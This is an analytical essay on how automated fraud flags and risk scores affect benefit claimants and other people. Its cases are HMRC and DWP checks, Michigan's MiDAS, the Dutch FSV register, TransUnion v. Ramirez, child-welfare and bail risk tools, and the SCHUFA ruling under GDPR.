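HMRC had expected eligible families to face a "small additional administrational burden", and considered this better than asking every claimant to reconfirm their eligibility periodically. It then handled over 22,500 calls from claimants. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. That is about 23p for each person HMRC cleared, which shows that we can learn little about C from an agency's own accounts.

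An agency can deal with people who don't reply without suspending everyone at the start. The best argument for suspending first is that people who have moved abroad may ignore letters, and that HMRC may never recover what it pays them. In January 2026, about 5,600 people in the first rollout still hadn't responded to any contact. In the second rollout, which began in March 2026, HMRC instead writes first and allows at least a month for a reply. It suspends payment only if none comes, then allows another month before deciding whether to end the claim.

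HMRC also put the payroll check back at the start, added ferry and Channel Tunnel records, and excluded Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled to Ireland. Claimants now must provide two kinds of evidence, down from four in the first rollout. HMRC capped new enquiries at 50 a week at first, then at about 100 from late April, compared with more than 5,000 a week at the peak of the first rollout.

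Waiting can cost more than this when a payment is made only once, as with a Universal Credit advance, because DWP can't stop the rest of it later. The figures in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* imply a saving of at most about £700 for each request that staff rejected. If B is £700 and the model's precision is 2.9%, the low estimate from earlier, a pause is worthwhile if it harms an honest claimant by less than about £21. With the high estimate of 22%, the limit is about £200.

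These sums leave out staff time, and £21 is not much for someone with no food in the house. Still, the median delay was one day. DWP's pause may well be easier to defend than HMRC's suspension, even though DWP's flags are probably wrong more often.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Between 2013 and 2015, the US state of Michigan ran the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) for unemployment benefits. MiDAS compared records about claimants and treated discrepancies, however small, as fraud, whereas HMRC treated its matches as questions. Claimants had 10 days to respond to a flag. States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) describes how the system worked, drawing partly on the Benefits Technology Advocacy Hub.

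MiDAS created some of the discrepancies itself by averaging a person's income over time instead of looking at individual pay cheques. Suppose a woman earns $6,000 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and truthfully reports no earnings after that. Averaging makes it look as though she earned about $460 every week, including the weeks in which she claimed benefits.

Within two years the system had charged more than 40,000 people with misrepresentation. The state demanded about five times what it had paid them, and it took money by intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages. Claimants could get a person to look at the case by appealing to an administrative law judge. Michele Gilman, a law professor, told States Newsroom that these appeals were close to meaningless because nobody could explain how the system had reached its findings.

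The state later reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings and concluded that 93% did not involve fraud. The table requires a 95% chance of guilt for a penalty, but the chance for these findings was only 7%. An official could defend penalizing people on that basis only by believing that penalizing an innocent person does less than one-thirteenth as much harm as penalizing a fraudster does good. Some of the cleared claimants may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake, but that would justify asking for the money back, not a fraud penalty.

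Published accounts of MiDAS disagree on several points. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused, while States Newsroom reports that about 40,000 were accused. The review supports a figure of roughly 20,500 wrong findings among the cases it covered and leaves the other cases unresolved. States Newsroom attributes the review to Michigan's Auditor General, while Blake mentions only a state review. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) refers to "400% interest", but a demand for five times the benefit fits repayment plus a penalty of four times the overpayment.

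In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action, that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. Michigan Public reports that in 2024 the state finalized a $20 million settlement over the false accusations. It covered about 3,000 people, an average of less than $7,000 each before any legal fees. More than 1,000 of the people accused had already declared bankruptcy because they couldn't pay. HMRC could restore and backdate a suspended payment, but the Michigan settlement couldn't reverse these bankruptcies.

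### Flags that select a case for review

Officials describe the newer benefit tools as ways to choose which cases staff should look at, so by that description their flags belong in the first row of the table. One such tool is the AI model that DWP has been testing to select claims for Targeted Case Reviews. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a claim "at risk of being incorrect" may be paying too much or too little, or may involve fraud.

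That seems a low enough bar for a letter asking for documents. The 24% error rate in DWP's random sample is above the invented 10% threshold for a letter, though that threshold was for fraud. If a review really took claimants no more than an afternoon, DWP could justify reviewing everyone, and the model would only help it decide which claims its limited staff should review first.

Payment generally continues during a Targeted Case Review unless the claimant misses the two-week deadline for evidence. HMRC's second rollout followed the same order but gave people twice as long to reply. A claimant who is ill, or who is waiting for evidence from a bank or landlord, can therefore miss the deadline and move from the first row of the table to the second.

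The DWP used to pause payment while a person reviewed each high-scoring claim, according to a diagram in The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023). *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* reports that by May 2024 a senior DWP official, Neil Couling, had told MPs that the department no longer routinely suspended flagged claims, following "feedback from claimants and elected representatives". The change can't have covered everything, because in October 2025 the National Audit Office still described a pause on flagged advances.

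Ending automatic pauses doesn't end all suspensions. Jamie Thunder of Z2K, an anti-poverty charity, welcomed the change but told Big Issue that suspensions by DWP's review team could last for months. He added that they could be devastating whether a person or a machine had started them.

A review can be hard on a claimant even when payments continue. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a woman describes the effect of repeated reviews of her claim, which DWP carried out although it knew she had a history of suicidal thoughts. One account can't show how common this is, but it does show that the harm from a review letter (C) varies greatly between people and can build up with each letter. A selection model could easily cause repeated reviews by detecting the same features in the same claim each time, unless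 DWP limits how often it reviews one person.

Several US states have bought tools for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps about 36 million people buy food. They did so because, from the 2028 fiscal year, most states with payment error rates of 6% or more will have to pay 5% to 15% of the cost of benefits, which the federal government has covered until now. The national error rate was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year.

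Michigan's MiCARA tool combines AI with rule-based indicators and looks for inconsistencies before staff approve a case. It carried out 17,500 reviews in three months. Michigan Public reports that it found a little over $150,000 in potential errors in about 1,500 of them, or roughly $100 a case. The state hasn't disclosed how often the tool flags a case wrongly. Nevada spent about $1 million on software that scores potential errors by risk so that staff can start with the most likely ones. West Virginia has bought the same product and expects it to be fully working by early 2027. Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for machine learning.

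According to Blake, all of these states except Florida have said the systems assist caseworkers and don't replace them. Keeping caseworkers involved protects people to a degree that depends on how the caseworkers treat a flag.

Michigan officials have given conflicting accounts of what the state's flag means. In an August 2025 press release, the state said that payment errors are mostly unintentional and "not an indicator of fraud" (State of Michigan, 2025). States Newsroom reported that in March 2026 David Knezek, the health department's chief operating officer, told state senators the tool would let staff target the cases "most likely for fraud". A wrong pay slip calls for a phone call, but a caseworker told to look for fraud may do something else.

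Officials reviewing an existing Universal Credit claim have to decide whether to stop the payment during the review, but a new SNAP applicant has no payment to stop. If the tool flags an application before approval and staff take a week to resolve it, the family waits a week for food money, and nobody records a suspension. Federal deadlines are supposed to limit the wait to 30 days for most applications and seven for the poorest households. Nevada says its system hasn't delayed any benefits or led to any wrongful denials. In Michigan, the American Civil Liberties Union has asked what safeguards stop the state from withholding correct payments, and has requested the records.

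The new federal rule gives states a reason to err toward refusing eligible families. The payment error rate counts overpayments and underpayments to households that receive SNAP, but not eligible families whom a state wrongly turns away. The federal government measures those mistakes separately, and they don't add to a state's share of the bill. For a state that looks only at that bill, C for wrongly refusing a family is close to zero, so almost any flag would justify a refusal.

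## Labels that change meaning when they are passed on

Staff at Baird's agency can treat a flag sensibly if they know that most flagged claimants are honest. The analysts who set the threshold know this, and caseworkers learn it after clearing dozens of flagged claims. But suppose Baird falls behind with his council tax during the hold and asks the local council for time to pay. The council can see only one line of his benefit file, "suspended: fraud risk".

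That line leaves out his score and the reasons for it, so the council officer can interpret the words only by how her own office uses them. If the council writes "fraud" only on cases it has proved, she will probably assume that the agency does too, and refuse him.

If the flagged people who ask the council for time to pay are typical, about 85 of every 100 such refusals hit honest people, and the agency never hears about them. The mistake can also return disguised as confirmation. If the council records Baird as a "known fraud risk" and the agency later asks what the council knows about him, the agency will hear its own suspicion from what looks like a second source. (Software agents that pass summaries to one another can lose qualifications in the same way.)

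### A tick with two meanings

From 2013 to February 2020, the Dutch tax authority kept a register called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), roughly "fraud-signalling facility". The authority's benefits department, which paid allowances for rent, healthcare, childcare and children, used FSV to record tips and other signs of possible fraud. Each entry had fixed fields, a free-text box and several checkboxes, one marked "1x1".

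The 1x1 tick was an instruction for a special team in the collections department to handle a person's debts by hand. The benefits department used it to mark possible fraud, but collections took it to mean proven fraud, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2021), a letter from two junior finance ministers to the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

People who owed the authority money for overpaid benefits could normally repay it in 24 monthly instalments. Those who couldn't afford that could ask for a personal payment plan based on their means, or for a debt settlement in which all their creditors accepted a joint offer. Both options required good faith. Someone with a debt of €24,000 who was refused both had to repay €1,000 a month, whatever they earned.

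From 2017, collections staff were supposed to check what the tick meant by asking the benefits department's investigators whether the person was to blame for the debt. But when staff were busy, they sometimes looked in FSV themselves, and a tick could lead directly to a refusal, according to the October draft of *Onderzoek effecten FSV Toeslagen* (2021), a study of the register by the consulting firm PwC.

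Managers share responsibility for this, because a written work instruction told collections staff to refuse debt settlement if a single debt exceeded €10,000 and the person had a fraud report in FSV or a separate label for "intent or gross negligence", or both. In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022), a set of written answers to parliament, the government conceded that staff did follow such instructions, although this was never official policy. An earlier draft of the study, PwC's *Effecten Fraude Signaleringsvoorziening op toeslaggerechtigden* (2021), gives the reasoning behind the instruction's 2014 version, which was that the authority should not reward fraudsters by forgiving their debts. That rule is defensible for people who have committed fraud, but the instruction applied it to a register of unproven reports.

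Some entries weren't reports of fraud. According to the October draft, about 70% of the benefits department's entries came from fraud signals and 20% from requests for information, while the other 10% had no known origin. One "request" was a phone call from a person asking how long the department would take to assess their documents, because they were running out of money. Another involved a homeowner who discovered that someone had been claiming rent benefit in his name. Staff had ticked 1x1 for 47% of the people entered because of a fraud signal, 36% of those in the request category, and 67% of those whose entries had no known origin.

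### What PwC found in the files

The final version of PwC's *Onderzoek effecten FSV Toeslagen* (2021) reconstructs the files of 450 people and extrapolates from them to all 9,084 people whom the benefits department entered in FSV between 2014 and 2019. Some of the results below come directly from the full register instead.

| Finding | People | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the 1x1 tick | 4,108 | 45% | Full count |
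| Had the tick and were refused a payment plan or debt settlement | about 1,000 | 12% | Sample |
| Were put on a watch list | 4,343 | 48% | Full count |
| Had an entry that staff never deleted | 9,063 | 99.8% | Full count |
| Lost a benefit although nobody had established an irregularity | about 500 | 6% | Sample |

The 12% figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points if the files are treated as a simple random sample, though PwC's design was more complicated. The tax authority's own search for possibly unjustified refusals of debt settlement identified between 1,000 and 1,800 people from this group, which is consistent with PwC's estimate.

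Software normally processed benefit applications and changes almost at once, but if a person was on the watch list, staff had to check each one by hand. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average. For 308 of them, at least one check took more than a year. About 400 people remained on the list after the department had concluded that their benefits were correct.

### How much of the harm came from the tick

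FSV had no automatic links to other systems and, as the ministers' letter notes, did nothing without human intervention. PwC blamed much of the harm on how the benefits department handled cases. Its researchers found dozens of different routes through a supposedly standard procedure and had to consult about ten systems to piece together one person's file. In the October draft, PwC called the register one source of the problems but not the root cause.

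The lack of automatic links seems to me a weak defence, because an organization can create a trigger rule with a spreadsheet and a memo. Here, staff copied the ticks into the system that collections used, and the work instruction then set out what their colleagues should do about fraud entries.

A harder objection is that PwC didn't reassess whether the suspicions were justified. The department had concluded that 64% of the people in the register received benefits "unlawfully", but this meant only that the amount was wrong, for example because someone reported a pay rise late. Many of them therefore owed money, and collections may have had other reasons to refuse them a repayment plan. The ministers also accepted that nobody could fully demonstrate a direct link between the tick and the refusals.

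The order of events is also unclear in many cases. About 14% of the people in the register were there because collections had asked the benefits investigators about their request for a payment plan or debt settlement, so asking for help with a debt could put someone in the fraud register. Roughly 500 of the estimated 1,000 refusals involved people in the request category, and PwC suggests that refusals prompted some of the questions to investigators. If the refusal came before the entry, the tick can't have caused the refusal. The usual account of FSV is better supported for the other half.

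PwC's second study, *Onderzoek effecten FSV Particulieren* (2021), at first looks like much better evidence of causation. It uses a sample of 480 entries to study the 114,978 people whom the department for private taxpayers had registered. About 5,000 people asked for debt relief after being registered. Around 3,900 people with the tick were refused, although nobody had found intent or gross negligence. PwC considered this too many to be a coincidence.

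To support that conclusion, PwC would need to show how often collections refused similar people without the tick, which it doesn't. People with the tick probably had more debt to begin with, since only 40% of registered people had it, but at least 78% of applicants did if the 3,900 were all among the 5,000 applicants. The 3,900 are also only about 3.4% of the total, which would be around 16 files in an evenly weighted sample. This makes 3,900 a poor estimate of how many refusals the tick caused. I still think it probably caused many, mainly because some collections staff told PwC that they had read it as proven fraud.

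About 4,800 private taxpayers with the tick were also refused relief on debts they ran up in later years, possibly because of the old entry. The third study, PwC's *Onderzoek effecten FSV MKB* (2022), found about 500 business owners with the tick who had a relative who was later refused relief. The suspicion recorded about the owner may have become a reason to refuse the relative.

### When the register did feed a model

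The department for small businesses used FSV differently, in a risk model that helped set priorities for inspections. The model counted an FSV entry as a yes or no. It included entries from the other two departments and didn't filter out requests for help, victims of identity fraud or closed investigations. Reporting a stolen identity could therefore raise a business owner's risk score.

The department checked 11% of businesses on the register and 6% of comparable businesses that weren't on it. Part of this gap may reflect good reasons for suspicion, and some entries followed an investigation instead of prompting one. PwC couldn't isolate the register's effect because the department had kept poor records of its risk analyses. Many staff used FSV information without knowing it, because an information desk had combined it with other material before sending it to them. They therefore had no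 reason to ask what an FSV entry meant.

### "Intent or gross negligence"

The label for intent or gross negligence was supposed to record a conclusion, so collections had more reason to rely on it than on the tick. But the label came from two separate legal tests. The first was whether a person had deliberately or very carelessly obtained a benefit they weren't entitled to, which could lead to a fine or a criminal investigation. The second was whether the person was to blame for the debt. Someone found to blame could be barred from a personal payment plan and from debt settlement. If they had also missed payments under the standard 24-month arrangement, they had to repay everything at once.

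Officials abbreviated the first test as "OGS" and the second as "O/GS". In practice, PwC found, staff treated them as the same thing.

The evidence for the second test could be quite thin. One criterion was whether the person had answered earlier requests for information. Yet about 500 of the 2,300 people who sent in evidence never got a response, and others said they had sent documents that the department had no record of. The department could lose a parent's letter and then blame her for not answering, and the next official might read that as a finding of deliberate fraud.

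About 2,000 of the 9,084 people had the O/GS label. For roughly 1,000 people, PwC found no report explaining the decision, so a collections officer looking for the reasons would often have found none.

### The childcare benefits scandal and its risk model

These labels were part of a larger scandal. For years the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay whole years of childcare benefit, often over small errors or missing paperwork. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called this an unprecedented injustice, and the Dutch government resigned the following month. Childcare claimants were the most likely to have the 1x1 tick, at 57%, compared with 21% of people registered over rent benefit.

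The benefits department also had a risk-scoring model, which people often confuse with FSV. It scored applications and sent those with the highest scores to staff for a manual check. According to Amnesty International, those staff received no explanation of why a score was high. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators had been whether an applicant was a Dutch national, and ruled this discriminatory.

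As far as PwC could tell, the benefits department's model didn't use entries from the FSV register, and its scores didn't put people in the register. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022), a later set of answers to parliament, confirms that the model and the register had no direct system link. It also shows that PwC never examined the model, so the evidence is decent on the software but weaker on what staff did with its results.

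### Entries that outlived the register

Staff removed the entries of only 21 of the 9,084 people. In the early years about 4,500 employees could read the register, and it kept no log of who viewed or exported entries. A button in the application turned any person's entry into a Word document. PwC found more than 25 extracts on the benefits department's network drives after the department said it had cleaned them.

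Switching FSV off in February 2020 therefore didn't withdraw its labels. One small-business office was still using information from FSV two years later, and PwC found notes about FSV signals on roughly 20,000 business owners in two other systems that staff could still consult. An expiry date on the original entries would have done little to help these people unless it had also applied to every copy.

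PwC found that tax authority staff had already shared data with 16 private organizations, including seven housing associations and two insurers. In 262 emails to outside bodies, staff had written in the subject line that the matter was registered in FSV, apparently just to show that someone had dealt with it. A housing officer who knew what the initials stood for could easily have taken this note as a warning about a tenant.

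### What people could get back

The childcare recovery scheme offered at least €30,000 to each parent recognized as a victim, and closed to new applications at the end of 2023. It didn't reach everyone harmed by the register. When the ministers wrote in December 2021, about 3,600 of the 9,084 people had applied to the body handling recovery. Around 5,000 had not applied, had no O/GS label and hadn't been found in the search for refused debt settlements. The ministers were still investigating whether the register had harmed these people in some other way.

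In May 2022 the government was still designing a separate scheme for people harmed by FSV. It took the legal position that recording a signal about someone isn't unlawful in itself, even if the signal later proves wrong, but it acknowledged that the way the authority had processed the data lacked a sufficient legal basis. People could claim for resulting damage under European data protection law, but they generally had to prove both the damage and its cause. This is hard for someone whose file lacks the relevant report and whose entry has no log of who read it. The government argued for a scheme that wouldn't require individual claims because such claims were difficult.

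### TransUnion and the desk drawer

American law has dealt with a similar problem in credit files. In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. The dealer ran a credit check, and the report from TransUnion carried an alert that his name matched one on a US Treasury sanctions list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others American businesses may not deal with. The salesman told Ramirez that he was on a terrorist list, and Ramirez's wife bought the car instead.

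Ramirez wasn't on the list. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names, not dates of birth or other details. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files, arguing that the company had broken a federal law requiring reasonable procedures to keep reports accurate. During the seven months covered by the case, TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to potential creditors. There was no evidence that any creditor had received the alerts about the other 6,332 in that period.

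In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that only the 1,853 people whose reports had been sent out could claim damages for the inaccurate alerts. A plaintiff in federal court must have suffered a concrete harm, which the majority said should resemble a harm courts have traditionally recognized. It compared sending the reports to defamation, which requires someone to communicate a damaging statement to a third party. It compared the remaining files to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. The risk that TransUnion might send an alert later could support a request for an order to stop it, but did not by itself justify damages.

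TransUnion argued that its alerts were accurate because they identified people only as "potential" matches. The majority replied that being labelled a potential terrorist does harm closely related to that of being labelled a terrorist. The salesman's reaction supports this. A hedge protects people only if the reader understands it and has a reason to act on it. A car dealer who faces penalties for selling to the wrong person has a strong reason to ignore it.

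In the main dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas argued that Congress had given each person a right to reasonable care over their own file, and that violating a private right had historically been enough to bring a case. Justice Elena Kagan, in a separate dissent, asked why it was so speculative that a company that sells credit reports would sell one. According to figures in the case, TransUnion had sent out 23% of the files in seven months. If everyone's chance of having their file sent out had stayed the same from month to month, that share would have risen to about 36% in a year and 73% in three years. People who rarely apply for credit would face a lower risk, but the dissenters were surely right that TransUnion often sent files out.

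The majority's distinction works best if an organization's own staff do nothing with the labels in its files, so it would fit FSV badly. Collections and benefits belonged to the same tax authority, so a tick could lead the authority to refuse someone a payment plan without the label ever reaching a third party. That person could show a court a concrete financial loss. Someone whose entry was never used would be in much the same position as the 6,332, even though 4,500 people could open the entry.

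## What human reviewers do with a label, and when the label counts as the decision

Organizations often reassure people that a human checks every flag before anything serious happens. Suppose the model at Colin Baird's agency flags 5,850 claims a year, 900 of them fraudulent, and a caseworker reviews each one before refusing it. If the caseworkers agree with every flag, the review only adds a delay. If they overturn 30% of flags at random, they spare 1,485 honest claimants and 270 fraudsters, and 85% of the people they refuse are still honest.

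So counting overrides doesn't show that the agency's review works. The caseworkers have to overturn the wrong flags and keep the right ones. Suppose they are good at this, clearing 80% of the honest claimants and catching 95% of the fraudsters. They spare 3,960 honest people, but they also refuse 990 honest people and 855 fraudsters, so more than half of their refusals are mistakes. To cut that to one in ten, they could wrongly refuse no more than about 2% of the honest claimants they see.

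Over-reliance, which psychologists call automation bias, means following automated advice despite available information that it is wrong, or missing a problem because the software did not flag it. Selective adherence means following the advice when it fits what the reviewer already expected, often a stereotype, and discounting it otherwise. A reviewer who does this may overrule the software often and look independent while making its results less fair.

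### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided an unusually good test of over-reliance on automated scores. From August 2016, staff on the county's child-welfare hotline saw a score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to send an investigator to a family. The score estimated how likely the children were to be reported again or removed from home. If any child's removal score reached 18, the system labeled the family "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

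For a time, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so staff saw some wrong scores and labels. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done. Their data covered 11,802 referrals, excluding those the law required staff to investigate.

| Referrals | Share investigated |
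|---|---|
| All, before and after the tool arrived | about 45% |
| Recalculated score made them "mandatory", before the tool | 58% |
| Recalculated score made them "mandatory", after the tool | 71% |
| Shown to staff as "mandatory" | 66% |
| Wrongly shown to staff as "mandatory" | 57% |

The tool evidently changed what staff did. But they left alone a third of the families labeled "mandatory" and followed the label less often when it was wrong.

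Staff were even better at noticing scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those who should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the visited families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others they visited, so staff were right to investigate the first group more often.

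The results for families wrongly labeled "mandatory" are harder to interpret. Staff investigated 57% of them, well above the 45% average. These families probably did have higher risks than average, which would justify some of the gap, but the wrong label may also have caused some needless investigations. Some mismatches between the original and recalculated scores also had nothing to do with the fault. A case file can change after the call, for instance when staff identify a different adult as the perpetrator, and the recalculated score would include the change. A worker who heard about that adult on the phone would seem to be correcting a faulty score when she was using information the model didn't have. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes probably affected the scores less than the fault did.

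### Scores that helped without deciding

The Allegheny study had no comparison group working without the tool at the same time. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial that did, with a sample of 4,681 in a US county. Teams of about six social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random subset of families, they could also look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care. No score triggered any action, and consulting it was voluntary. The teams consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

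Children whose teams had the scores went on to have 29% fewer injury-related hospitalizations than children in the other group. The difference was six percentage points, which implies rates of about 15% and 21%. Teams investigated the same share of families in both groups. The scores seemed to be a reason to investigate high-scoring children more often, but the teams that had them didn't, so the benefit can't have come from that.

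The teams' written notes point to another explanation. Because the score already summarized a family's history, the teams could give more attention to the new allegation, the other children in the report and which adult had custody. They became better at choosing families using information the model didn't have.

Grimon and Mills also considered a trigger rule requiring an investigation above a certain score, and concluded that it probably wouldn't help. Workers with the tool had identified high-scoring children who would come to little harm, and the rule would have sent investigators to those families anyway. This is good evidence for keeping such a score advisory, though the estimates for decisions by the algorithm alone are imprecise.

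Supervisors in Northampton County used their scores more directly. In a randomized evaluation of 4,752 child referrals, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* found that access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, with no evidence that racial disparities widened. However, fewer reports are weaker evidence than fewer injuries that children are safer, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a teacher or neighbour might report. Haim (2026) describes the effects found in recent studies of child-protection algorithms as mixed, and even these two encouraging trials suggest different explanations of how a score helps.

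### Judges who went their own way

Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. If judges had followed every recommendation, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to figures from the American Constitution Society (2018). It rose by only 4 points, from 63% to 67%. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that even this increase faded as judges returned to their old habits.

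Kentucky also removed the judge from some release decisions. Under its Administrative Release programme, which Albright (2025) studied, people arrested for certain misdemeanours between 2013 and 2017 were released automatically if they had low risk scores. A low score could therefore be either advice a judge could ignore or a guarantee of release, depending on the charge.

Judges who often reject a tool's recommendations may also reject them more often for some racial groups than for others. New York City's assessment tool recommended releasing people without bail in 88% of cases from 2021 to 2023, at similar rates across racial groups. The Pretrial Justice Institute (2025) reports that in violent felony cases, judges followed those recommendations for 43% of white defendants, 32% of Hispanic defendants and 26% of Black defendants. This looks like selective adherence, but the percentages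 are raw, and judges may have been responding to differences between the cases that the tool didn't capture.

De-Arteaga and colleagues summarize an earlier study by Albright, which found that the racial gap in detention in Kentucky grew after judges began receiving risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges generally overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants. In Allegheny County, by contrast, hotline staff showed no comparable difference in how they treated "mandatory" cases involving Black and white children.

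### Testing the two biases separately

Experiments can separate a judge's prejudice from the facts of a case, which is hard to do with court data. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts using a prediction of each teacher's performance and other information that gave them reason to doubt the prediction. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

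In the first experiment, 605 people followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. The same was true of the 904 people in the second, but they followed a prediction from either source more when it fitted a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic background. In the third, 1,345 civil servants neither followed the algorithm more than the expert nor followed predictions more when they fitted the stereotype.

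Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the recent childcare benefits scandal had made Dutch civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but no civil servants took part before the scandal, so they may never have behaved like the public. The lack of special deference to algorithms also doesn't rule out overreliance on them, because people who trust a machine and an expert equally may still trust both too much.

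In two experiments from 2025, human reviewers did not reliably correct biased AI recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to screen job applicants with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany on hiring and lending decisions. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination.

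### Why some reviewers catch mistakes

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the reviewers had very different information. The résumés in Wilson's experiment were matched in quality, so participants had little reason to reject the AI's choice. Allegheny's hotline staff had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still showed the correct history when the model was receiving zeros. They had also learned to read those records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff hired later would do as well. This seems the most worrying open question about their result, since an agency gradually loses everyone who has worked without the software.

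Earlier research links time pressure to over-reliance, and Dutch collections staff took shortcuts through the fraud register when they were busy. But a short review can work if the reviewer spends it on facts that the model doesn't have. The teams in Grimon and Mills's trial had only minutes for each family. They divided the work, with one person looking up a source while another wrote down the main points, and the score saved them some searching.

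Reviewers need discretion in practice as well as on paper. A Kentucky judge could depart from a recommendation fairly easily, whereas an Allegheny worker needed a supervisor's signature to do so for a family labeled "mandatory". Superiors can also overrule staff who disagree with a machine, as happened when US officials cancelled humanities grants.

Reviewers may also follow a label because it protects them from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, newspapers may report it, but nobody can identify the detained people who would have behaved well if released. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared Kentucky cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by about 40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected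 judges from blame if things went wrong. The recommendation had an effect beyond that of the prediction behind it, which also counts against the view that a label only informs.

In Baird's agency, blame would have the opposite effect. A caseworker is responsible for the mistake if she clears a flagged claim that later proves fraudulent, but if she keeps an honest claimant waiting, she has followed procedure. She also sees only "high fraud risk" and has a queue of other files, so she will probably accept too many flags. DWP reduces this pressure by hiding its model's flags from caseworkers, but that also prevents them from using the score to decide where else to look, as Grimon and Mills's teams did.

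### How a credit score became a decision

European law gives people certain rights when software makes an important decision about them, so when a person approves what a score suggests, it matters whether the person or the software made the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. It forbids them unless they are necessary for a contract, authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the organization relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

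A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person signs it. European regulators' guidance requires meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the result. By that standard, a caseworker who isn't allowed to overturn a flag isn't making the decision.

The problem is harder when one company produces the score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. After a lender refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA provided the score and a general outline of the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

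In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice rejected that argument in case C-634/21. It read "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include calculating a probability, and the calculation was plainly automated profiling. The remaining condition was that the score itself significantly affect the applicant, and the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was insufficient. The Court of Justice held that calculating a score is an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

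Much of the reasoning concerned a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give the applicant the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The bank might have to give one but usually couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The bank could also have a clerk approve each refusal and argue that its own decision wasn't solely automated. The applicant would then have no one to challenge about the score that had determined the refusal.

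The ruling didn't ban credit scoring. National courts still have to establish how heavily the client relies on the score and whether an exception applies. In SCHUFA's case, the German court had to decide whether a provision of German data protection law validly authorized the scoring, and the Court of Justice expressed doubts that it did.

### Measuring "draws strongly"

The Court gave no percentage for strong reliance, and counting how often reviewers consult a score or agree with it can mislead. The teams Grimon and Mills studied consulted the score in at least 73% of decisions, yet it didn't make them investigate high-scoring children more often. Agreement can mislead because a loan officer who checks each application carefully and one who just follows the score may both refuse most people with low scores.

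A court could test whether a score counts as the decision by comparing otherwise similar applicants just above and just below the cut-off. Suppose a bank refuses 95% of those just below it. If the bank also refuses 90% of those just above, the score has little effect. If it refuses only 20% of them, the score determines the outcome in most of these cases, even if a clerk signs every letter. Banks have the records needed for this comparison but applicants don't, so the test would work only if courts or regulators could make banks hand them over.

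The same reasoning could matter for a label like Baird's. His agency both produces the score and holds the payment, so no second organization is involved in that step. But the council that saw "suspended: fraud risk" also refused him time to pay his tax. If a council in an EU country almost always refused people with that label, a court might treat the agency's label as the decision. That would extend the ruling, which concerned a credit agency and private contracts.

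### Explanations and penalties

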